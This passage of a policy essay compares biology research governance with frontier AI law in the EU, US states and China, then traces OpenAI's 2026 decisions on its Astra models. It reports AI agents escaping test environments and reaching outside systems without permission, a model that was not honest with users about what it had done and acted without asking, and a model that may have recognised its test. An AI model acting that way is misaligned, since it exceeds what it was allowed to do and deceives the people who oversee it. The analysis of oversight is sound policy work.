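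The policy also defines the research it covers by predicted outcomes instead of a list of named viruses. This covers work that a list might miss, but it is harder to apply because researchers must predict an experiment's result before doing it. An institution that fails to recognise and report dangerous work may lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The American Society for Microbiology criticised the categories as so broad that they would hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

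Much of the system still had to be built when the policy came out. The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the guidance and the review body are in place.

Privately funded work remains outside the ban. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the US would take a new statute. Universities that receive federal life sciences money must report dangerous work that others pay for, but a company with no federal money is only strongly encouraged to follow similar procedures and warned that ignoring them may count against it later. Other laws still apply to such a company, including the federal rules on listed pathogens and toxins. A pending Senate bill, S. 854, would create a Life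 Sciences Research Security Board.

Purely computational work is also mostly exempt. Researchers may use software to design new biological agents unless the work involves a country or organisation of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes making such an agent. The White House plans to set up a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

### Who decided, and who escaped

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | H5N1, 2012 | Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Gain-of-function, from 2025 |
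|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A committee of researchers | Flu researchers | The US government, as funder | The US president, through the funding agencies |
| What the halt covered | Two types of experiment, worldwide | Work on H5N1 | New federal money for making three kinds of virus more dangerous | Federal money for work that might make any biological agent more dangerous |
| What ended it | The researchers' own conference | The researchers, after a year | A framework for reviewing proposals | A permanent ban replaces it for the worst cases; for the rest it lasts until the new review system is ready |
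| Who escaped | Nobody, as far as is known | Anyone who chose not to join | Privately funded laboratories, ten exempted projects, and grant holders who declined to pause | Laboratories without federal money |

Since 2017, the US government has made decisions about whether biology experiments are justified, but only when deciding whether to fund them. A funding condition works like a permit for a university laboratory that cannot do the experiment without NIH money, but it is only advice for a company that pays for its own research.

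### Should scientists govern themselves?

The first argument for self-governance is that scientists acted faster than the government. Berg's committee met in April 1974 and published its letter in July, and the conference had settled the conditions for resuming work by February 1975. The government took more than three years to replace the 2014 pause and fourteen months to replace the 2025 suspension.

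Specialists also tend to be better at defining which research should stop. A biologist reading the 1974 letter could tell whether a planned experiment belonged to one of the two types. In 2014 NIH had to write to the leaders of 18 projects and then discuss the details with each, and the pause stopped some flu surveillance that the government said it had not meant to stop. A ministry also seems unlikely to have come up with a bacterium that can't survive outside the laboratory.

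The scientists' moratorium also covered more countries than the government pause. The letter addressed scientists in every country, and they complied without inspectors or penalties. A US funding rule does not apply to a laboratory in another country unless American money funds its work.

The main objection to Asilomar is that the people who decided the research should continue wanted to do it themselves. Neighbours and the wider public had no vote, though they would bear part of the harm if an organism escaped. The same externality leads governments to decide about radiation. The scientists did start with precautions that they expected to relax, and their own laboratory staff would have been exposed first. But people with a stake in an activity tend to ask how to continue it safely rather than whether to continue it, and Asilomar's agenda fits that pattern.

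The scientists' expertise also had limits. The Asilomar statement acknowledges that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and that molecular biologists did not usually study this. They would need help from specialists in infection and ecology. Their training also did not make them experts on what risks the public should accept in return for better biology.

People still disagree about what Asilomar shows. Its good outcome doesn't prove that its method was good. The participants themselves thought many of the hazards might turn out to be smaller than they feared, and if so, a careless procedure might have ended just as well.

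Handing the decision to government doesn't remove self-interest either. In 2014 the head of the agency that funded a project also decided whether to exempt it from the pause. The UK's radiation rules forbid this kind of overlap. The 2026 US policy partly addresses the problem by requiring reviewers to have no conflicts of interest. The reviewers include experts in ethics and law enforcement as well as biology, but they only make a recommendation, and the funding agency makes the final decision.

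On this evidence, scientists governing themselves did well at deciding how to contain an experiment but barely tried to decide whether it was worth doing.

### What frontier AI lacks

Both halts in biology depended on conditions that frontier AI lacks, including a dominant public funder. NIH describes itself as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, so its funding rules reach most university laboratories. The leading AI developers pay for training runs with investors' money and their own revenue. A government could attach conditions to the AI services it buys, but a developer with enough private customers could do without the contract. Rules tied to public funding already miss privately funded biology laboratories, and they would miss nearly every large frontier AI project.

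Biologists also had little money at stake in 1974. Recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, as the Asilomar statement noted, so a laboratory that waited seven months lost time and perhaps some prestige. An AI company that stopped for seven months would still have to pay for staff and data centres while its customers moved to rivals. There are fewer frontier developers than there were molecular biologists, which should make an agreement easier to reach, but they compete much harder. Berg's committee included people running the experiments it wanted to stop, whereas the open letters calling for a pause in AI have come largely from people who don't control a training run.

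Containment is also harder for frontier models. At Asilomar, scientists agreed that they could proceed if the organisms stayed in the laboratory. For basic research this was a minor restriction, because they could share their findings without releasing the bacteria. But a frontier developer earns most of a model's revenue from users outside the company. Internal deployment is the closest equivalent to a sealed laboratory, but a model that can write to the company's own software isn't sealed in the sense that Berg's group meant. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer contain the model.

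In 1974, scientists could tell from an experiment's ingredients whether it was on the deferred list. The nearest equivalent in AI is a compute threshold, but the amount of computation predicts danger less well than the presence of a toxin gene does. A capability threshold looks more like the 2026 policy on dangerous research and has the same weakness, because the developer must either predict what the model will be able to do or wait until it exists to test it.

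The scale of a frontier training run makes it much harder to hide than a plasmid experiment, which fits in an ordinary laboratory. The Asilomar participants also expected less experienced groups to take up recombinant DNA work. Governments have less financial leverage over AI developers than NIH has over biologists, but a law requiring permission for the largest training runs would probably be easier to enforce than one covering every biology laboratory.

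## Frontier AI laws in force: notice and reports, not permission

EU and US laws require developers to tell officials about the largest models, publish how they manage the risks and report what goes wrong, but they don't require permission for a large training run. EU officials can also act against a model once it is on the market. China requires more of developers before they release a chatbot to the public, but it doesn't require permission to train one either.

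### The EU: a notice within two weeks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, includes any model with high-impact capabilities in this group, and presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below that threshold and can change the threshold as technology develops.

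The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The second condition can bring the notice forward by months. Developers allocate computing power in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will pass, according to Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A company that has reserved the chips for a very large run may therefore have to notify before the run starts.

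A permit system could use the same date, but Article 52 does not require the Commission's consent. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is classified as posing systemic risk and the heavier duties apply, while training continues.

Article 55 sets out those duties. The developer must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Article 53 also requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. In radiation protection terms, the risk duties are all optimization. The developer never has to weigh the model's benefits against its risks or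 explain why the model should exist.

The Commission's strongest powers apply later, once a model is on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Refusing can lead to a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Before making a request, officials may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run or deleting a model.

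### What the Commission has done with its powers

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It spent the year in between holding informal "technical compliance dialogues", which it still prefers to try first.

By then, AI agents had broken out of test environments at two developers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use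 Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had filed incident reports but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that officials had learned of some cases from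 the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She called information requests the usual first step and said investigations were also possible.

It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exempts testing. The Commission can answer that Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks arising from a model's development, and that Article 52 can require a notice during training. It would have a stronger case if the escaped model was already on the market. If the lawyers are right, the developer of an unreleased model must notify the Commission but has few other duties that officials can enforce.

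Even where the duties clearly apply, officials depend heavily on what companies tell them. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has started on part of this by building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

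### California, New York and Illinois

The three US state laws follow one template. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025, and New York then rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts New York's choice with the patchwork of state laws that some people fear. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. According to Dunne (2026), the three laws share definitions and appear to be coordinated, with New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding audits.

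SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, counting later fine-tuning as well as pre-training. A developer is covered as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is therefore not a frontier model in California, although its developer must notify the European Commission. SB 53 also places heavier duties on "large" developers, which are those with annual revenue above $500 million.

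| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus audit results |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
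| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The safety framework is a public document in which the developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to events such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The developer chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards but must then follow them. In California, a large developer that ignores its published framework breaks the law, whereas breaking a purely voluntary policy may only embarrass a company.

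SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This gives officials some information about systems that are not publicly visible. But a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in by escaped agents that hurt nobody would have to qualify on other grounds, for example because the model had deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

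From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company with lax standards can therefore pass. The center also reports that New York dropped a similar audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

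The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 with US securities law, because companies must disclose facts about themselves and the state does not judge which models are good or bad. This approach is spreading. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around publishing and implementing safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws.

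### The bans that legislators dropped

California and New York both came close to enacting stricter laws. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft of the model and the ability to shut it down completely. If a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, the developer could not have released it and could have used it only for training and reasonable evaluation.

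Even this was not a permit system, because the developer would have judged the risk itself, without an official's approval. The attorney general could have taken it to court if the judgement was wrong. Under the exception, a company could also have built and tested a very dangerous model, as long as it did nothing more with it.

The word "unreasonable" would still have made part of the justification question a legal one. In US negligence law, a risk is unreasonable when it outweighs the usefulness of the conduct that creates it. A court applying that test would have had to weigh a model's dangers against its benefits, much as the UK's Justifying Authority does for a reactor. The court would have done this only after the developer had built the model and perhaps released it.

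Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that regulating models by size and cost could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting or makes critical decisions. This second objection partly resembles the approach in radiation protection, where authorities judge uses. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and does not distinguish models by the setting in which people use them. The veto message alone therefore does not explain why he accepted one bill and refused the other. The most obvious difference is that SB 53 has no ban and lets developers set their own standards.

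New York's legislature passed its first version of RAISE in June 2025. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, arising in certain ways. As in California, the ban did not cover development or evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and they then replaced its text with one modelled on SB 53, which removed the ban. Hochul justified the change as creating a common benchmark for the two states. A common benchmark saves developers effort because they can write one framework for both states, but New York did not have to weaken its law to create one, since California could have moved towards New York.

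### The federal order of June 2026

The US has no federal statute on building frontier models. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May 2026 but delayed it because he disliked "certain aspects", according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). He reportedly changed course after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

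The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", so outsiders can't see where this capability threshold lies. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model still in development is covered and give the government access to it.

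That access lasts up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public release may come much later, so the order creates no 30-day waiting period before it. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing new AI models. This disclaimer applies only to that section, and the Commerce Department used separate export-control powers for its licence order to Anthropic later that month.

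### China: permission to open a service

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public there. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

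What the law calls a filing works much like a permit, because a company must complete it before opening the service. Under technical guidance from 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. Many of the risks listed in the guidance concern political content, discrimination or privacy. The company also has to check its training data. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the procedure, according to the regulator.

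Chinese officials can thus block a chatbot's public release until its answers satisfy them, which no EU or US official can do under the laws described here. But their approval covers how the service behaves, and a company whose filing stalls can still keep its model.

### One model under every regime

Suppose a US company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2028, when all the Illinois duties apply. Its chips perform 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a day, so pre-training takes 100 days. The company commits the chips 30 days before the run and releases the model on day 220. It hopes to sell the model worldwide, including in mainland China.

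| Day | What the company does | EU | California, New York, Illinois | US executive order (voluntary) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | Commits the chips | Notice due by day −16 | Safety framework already public | Can ask whether the model will be covered | Nothing |
| 1 to 100 | Pre-trains the model | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model | Follow the framework | The same | Nothing |
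| 130 | Lets its staff use the model | The same, though lawyers dispute enforcement | Include internal use in the next summary to California | The same | Nothing |
| 190 | Gives partners early access | Market duties, if this counts as placing it on the market | Publish a model report, unless partners only evaluate it | Government access can begin on day 160 | Nothing |
| 220 | Releases the model | Documentation and training summary ready | Model report public | Nothing | Assessment and filing before the public service opens |
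| Afterwards | Updates and sells it | Report incidents; the Commission can restrict or recall | Report incidents; yearly audit in Illinois | Nothing | Continued supervision of the service |

The company passes the EU threshold on day 4 and the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold on day 34. Neither changes its obligations, because the law already treats it as the developer of a model above those thresholds. A company that had not foreseen the size of its run would have until day 18 to notify the European Commission.

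In this example the Commission learns of the model about two weeks before training starts and 236 days before release. It could review the release during training without causing any delay. A review of the training run would have to fit into the two weeks or leave expensive chips idle.

### For and against notification

The first argument for notification is speed. The developer in the table has to stop and wait for an official only before opening a public service in China. A review as slow as the one for the Rolls-Royce reactor might not end until the model was obsolete. A mistaken refusal would also deprive people of benefits that nobody could measure afterwards.

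Notification also costs little. Large developers already test their models and write safety policies, so they can comply largely by putting existing documents into the required form. Officials don't need the staff to judge every project, and the revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heaviest duties.

The most persuasive argument for requiring notice and reports instead of permission is that governments need to learn first. An authority that had to rule on training runs tomorrow would have little evidence. Notices show governments which models are coming, and incident reports show how safeguards fail. The Commission can use this information to revise its threshold, and legislators could later use it to write sensible conditions for a permit.

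The events of 2026 weaken the argument from learning, though. Three months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. It was not mainly to blame for the delay, because it had sent its first requests within weeks, but it relied on companies that did not always know what had happened. Under a permit system, regulators could have refused permission because evidence was missing. A permit authority can learn too, and with more bargaining power, but not from experience with models it never allows.

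The objection about whether a model should exist is harder to answer. These laws do not require a developer to show that a model will do more good than harm, or any official to consider whether it will. Disclosure works reasonably well in securities law because the people who read the documents are deciding whether to risk their own money. Bystanders harmed by a model never chose to buy anything, so a warning in the developer's model report does little to protect them.

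Defenders of notification can reply that disclosure also informs legislators, courts and the press, who may act for such bystanders, and that public scrutiny makes companies more careful. This is a fair argument about safeguards but a weaker one about the decision to train, because a state safety framework describes general methods and the model report appears only around the time of release. The EU's AI Office does learn about a particular model earlier. But if officials there concluded from the notice on day −16 that a model would be too dangerous to build, they could ask questions and urge the company to reconsider, while their clear powers to restrict, withdraw or recall apply to a model already on the market.

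## OpenAI's Astra models in 2026: a developer decides at each stage

EU and US law leaves developers free to decide whether to train a model, let staff use it or continue a run that has produced worrying results. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI made a series of such decisions about Astra, a group of models with unusually strong hacking abilities, some of them after its models had reached external systems without permission. OpenAI published its reasons for most of these decisions, so outsiders can reconstruct what it decided, when and on what evidence.

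### The rules OpenAI wrote for itself

OpenAI started from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research), and sets two capability thresholds for each. A model that reaches the lower threshold, High, needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

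A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI has committed to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified safeguards and security standards suitable for such a model.

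A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The halt is less strict than it sounds, because OpenAI writes the standards that end it. The test for release covers only whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so a model can pass without anyone weighing its benefits against the harm that remains.

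### August: from the first doubt to clearance

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. Staff were already working with the model by then, so the decision concerned further development and internal use. OpenAI paused all internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring every task in which Astra acted as an agent, including during training and testing.

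Outsiders had little information. The announcement gave no test scores, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the release date was unclear. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

OpenAI had already restricted its research for a different reason. Right after the July incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each type of work before it resumed. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. This pause was based more on evidence about the company's defences than about any particular model. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical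 capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

That post appeared on 18 August, after smaller-scale training had resumed. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs and looked for more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused great cost and delay. It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

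On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) disclosed the restart four days later and announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

This time OpenAI published some evidence. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke into a well-protected browser and took control of a well-protected operating system.

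In the same post, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of cases and Astra in none. The first result leaves about one in twelve such requests for OpenAI's filters and monitoring to catch. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because Astra may have recognised the test. OpenAI designed both tests itself.

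OpenAI planned to make Astra broadly available but to give only a small group of testers its most advanced cyber abilities at first. It warned that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI cleared the model 26 days after its first doubts and released it in early September as GPT-6 Astra.

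### September: a second pause and a shelved model

After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It had restarted its largest run 23 days earlier, under requirements it considered sufficient. OpenAI announced the halt the following week, but its length became known only in November. It lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account. No outside authority had to agree before training resumed. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of a command.

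On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models it had paused. According to thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that internal tests had found the model worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

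OpenAI refused to release a model it had already built. The company hopes to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning and for later GPT-6 models, so the project continued after that product ended.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on television that the cancellation was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, the cancellation is weak evidence that developers will hold back dangerous models, since an assistant that hides its actions is also a poor product. The first Astra was a harder test because its hacking skills were valuable to customers and dangerous mainly to other people. OpenAI delayed it for weeks and then released it with restrictions.

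### Safety cases for training runs

Also on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

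*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜淑情, summarises OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run. The team behind the run first documents how it trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. A colleague then writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the team's safety argument, and the team must answer it. The documents then go to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a newly discovered problem undermines the argument, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI was still introducing these rules internally when it published them.

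The procedure puts the burden of proof on the people who want to train a model, as a permit system would, but only executives of the company that wants the model can veto a run. thezvi would give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff as well, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power to stop training. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes, so they don't cover pre-training, internal deployment or release.

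Safety cases are harder to write for training than for a finished product. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie them to deployment in a given context. During a training run, the system is still changing, and nobody has settled the context in which people will use it. A team can give good evidence that the computers around the model are secure, but much less about what the model will be able to do when the run ends.

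### What has happened since October

OpenAI has made some of its emergency measures routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. According to a company policy statement, OpenAI had already introduced a compulsory alignment test for Astra before wider internal use. It now also trains frontier models without live internet access.

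In November, four outside organisations that study or test AI models, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring inside OpenAI, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. After an earlier pilot, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported.

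According to the same report, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had pushed for more outside oversight. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. Whichever account is right, a developer can fire critics who work for it.

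### What a decision-maker can know at each gate

Astra passed through most of the points at which somebody can stop a model.

| Gate | Evidence available | Money already spent | Who could hold the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Forecasts from scaling laws; results from earlier models | Planning, data and reserved chips | Company leaders, or an authority that issues permits |
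| At checkpoints, including before further reinforcement learning | Tests of an unfinished model; records of its behaviour in training | A growing share of the training cost | Executives with a veto, or an authority with halt power |
| Before internal deployment | Tests of a nearly finished model | All of pre-training and most of post-training | Company leaders advised by a safety group, or an authority if the law covers internal use |
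| Before release | The same tests, experience from staff use and the findings of outside testers | Nearly everything, including safeguards | Company leaders, or an authority that can refuse release |

All the decisions OpenAI announced belong to the lower three rows. Its November reviews also begin only when a model is ready to leave the research stage, which includes pre-training.

The evidence improves further down the table, but it can still be incomplete at the third gate. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how staff tried a model built for long tasks and found failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company cut off access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

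Anyone who refuses to allow a model before pre-training is relying on forecasts and may block something harmless, but by the time of release the company has already taken the risk of building it. OpenAI recognised the danger in Astra only after its staff had access to the model.

Money already spent on training makes the dilemma worse. Suppose a company plans a model with a gross benefit of £900 million. Training will cost £500 million, running the model £50 million and safeguards another £50 million, and the harm that remains will cost other people £400 million. The total is £1,000 million, so the model would leave society £100 million worse off and nobody should build it. But if an authority considers the model only just before release, the £500 million for training has already been spent. Release would then bring £900 million of benefit for £500 million of remaining costs and harm, a gain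 of £400 million. A careful and impartial authority would therefore refuse the training run but approve the release of the same model.

An authority that decides only at the last stage will therefore approve some models that should never have been built. It could try to deter companies from building them by announcing in advance that it will refuse any model that fails the full calculation. But if a company built one anyway, the authority would have to refuse a model that was by then worth having.

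A July 2025 proposal would phase in government control at the first gate. Developers would at first only have to notify an authority of a planned training run. Later, the run's risks would also have to be assessed, and finally the run would need approval before it began, which makes the last phase a permit system. This order suits an inexperienced authority because officials would see many notices and assessments before they had to refuse anything.

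With prenotification, officials would have known that Astra's training run was coming, but the requirement would not have stopped it. A risk assessment would have given them a written forecast of Astra's cyber abilities to compare with the August test results. Under preapproval, an authority would have had to decide mainly on the record of earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached High, so officials had reason to expect that a stronger successor might reach Critical. They could have approved the run on condition that it stopped if a checkpoint came near that threshold. Such a rule would also need to define training runs broadly, because the run that OpenAI held until 28 August was reinforcement learning, which a permit for pre-training alone would not have covered.

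### Should developers decide because they know most?

Supporters of leaving these decisions to developers argue that nobody else knows the models as well. A developer runs the tests, keeps the training records and employs the people who built the system. In August no outsider could have warned about Astra, and the White House learned of the delay from OpenAI. The company announced restrictions the day after reaching its conclusion, whereas an official would first have had to request the documents.

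OpenAI paused training twice, delayed its largest run and cancelled a release, though no law required it to do so. According to Axios, the August decision may have been the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. These cases are evidence against the claim that commercial pressure makes such restraint impossible.

But OpenAI recognised some of the problems late, even though employees had foreseen them. Months before the July incident, two employees warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives went ahead with the tests, replying that they had to be done as quickly as possible so that the models would be ready on time. An OpenAI spokesman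 told the Times that the company takes such concerns seriously but needs to move faster on security.

OpenAI knows the most about Astra partly because it decides who else may study it. The embedded assessors' work shows that outsiders can study a model before release if the company lets them in, but the redactions show that OpenAI controls what they may publish. A permit authority could demand the same access by law. The developer's knowledge is a good reason to make it supply the evidence, as permit applicants do, but it doesn't follow that the developer should also judge that evidence.

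OpenAI also wrote the thresholds for its own decisions, chose most of the tests and decided what counted as sufficient. On 18 August, with its largest run still on hold, it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. The company that wanted to resume the run was therefore also writing the conditions for resuming it, although revising a policy after a surprise is sensible and regulators do it too. California law holds large developers to their published safety frameworks, but OpenAI's framework covers internal models only in some cases, so the law gives officials little control over the decision to restart a training run.

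Nothing outside OpenAI required it to keep its pauses in place, and each ended when its own leaders were satisfied. The leaders may have been right each time, but outsiders could not check their judgment beforehand and learned of the August restart only afterward.

Competition limits how far one developer can hold back alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a company post in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warn that a developer that does so can lose ground to rivals. Others have called for an industry-wide slowdown, while OpenAI proposes common thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not yet specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass.

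## Boards and trusts with the power to stop a model

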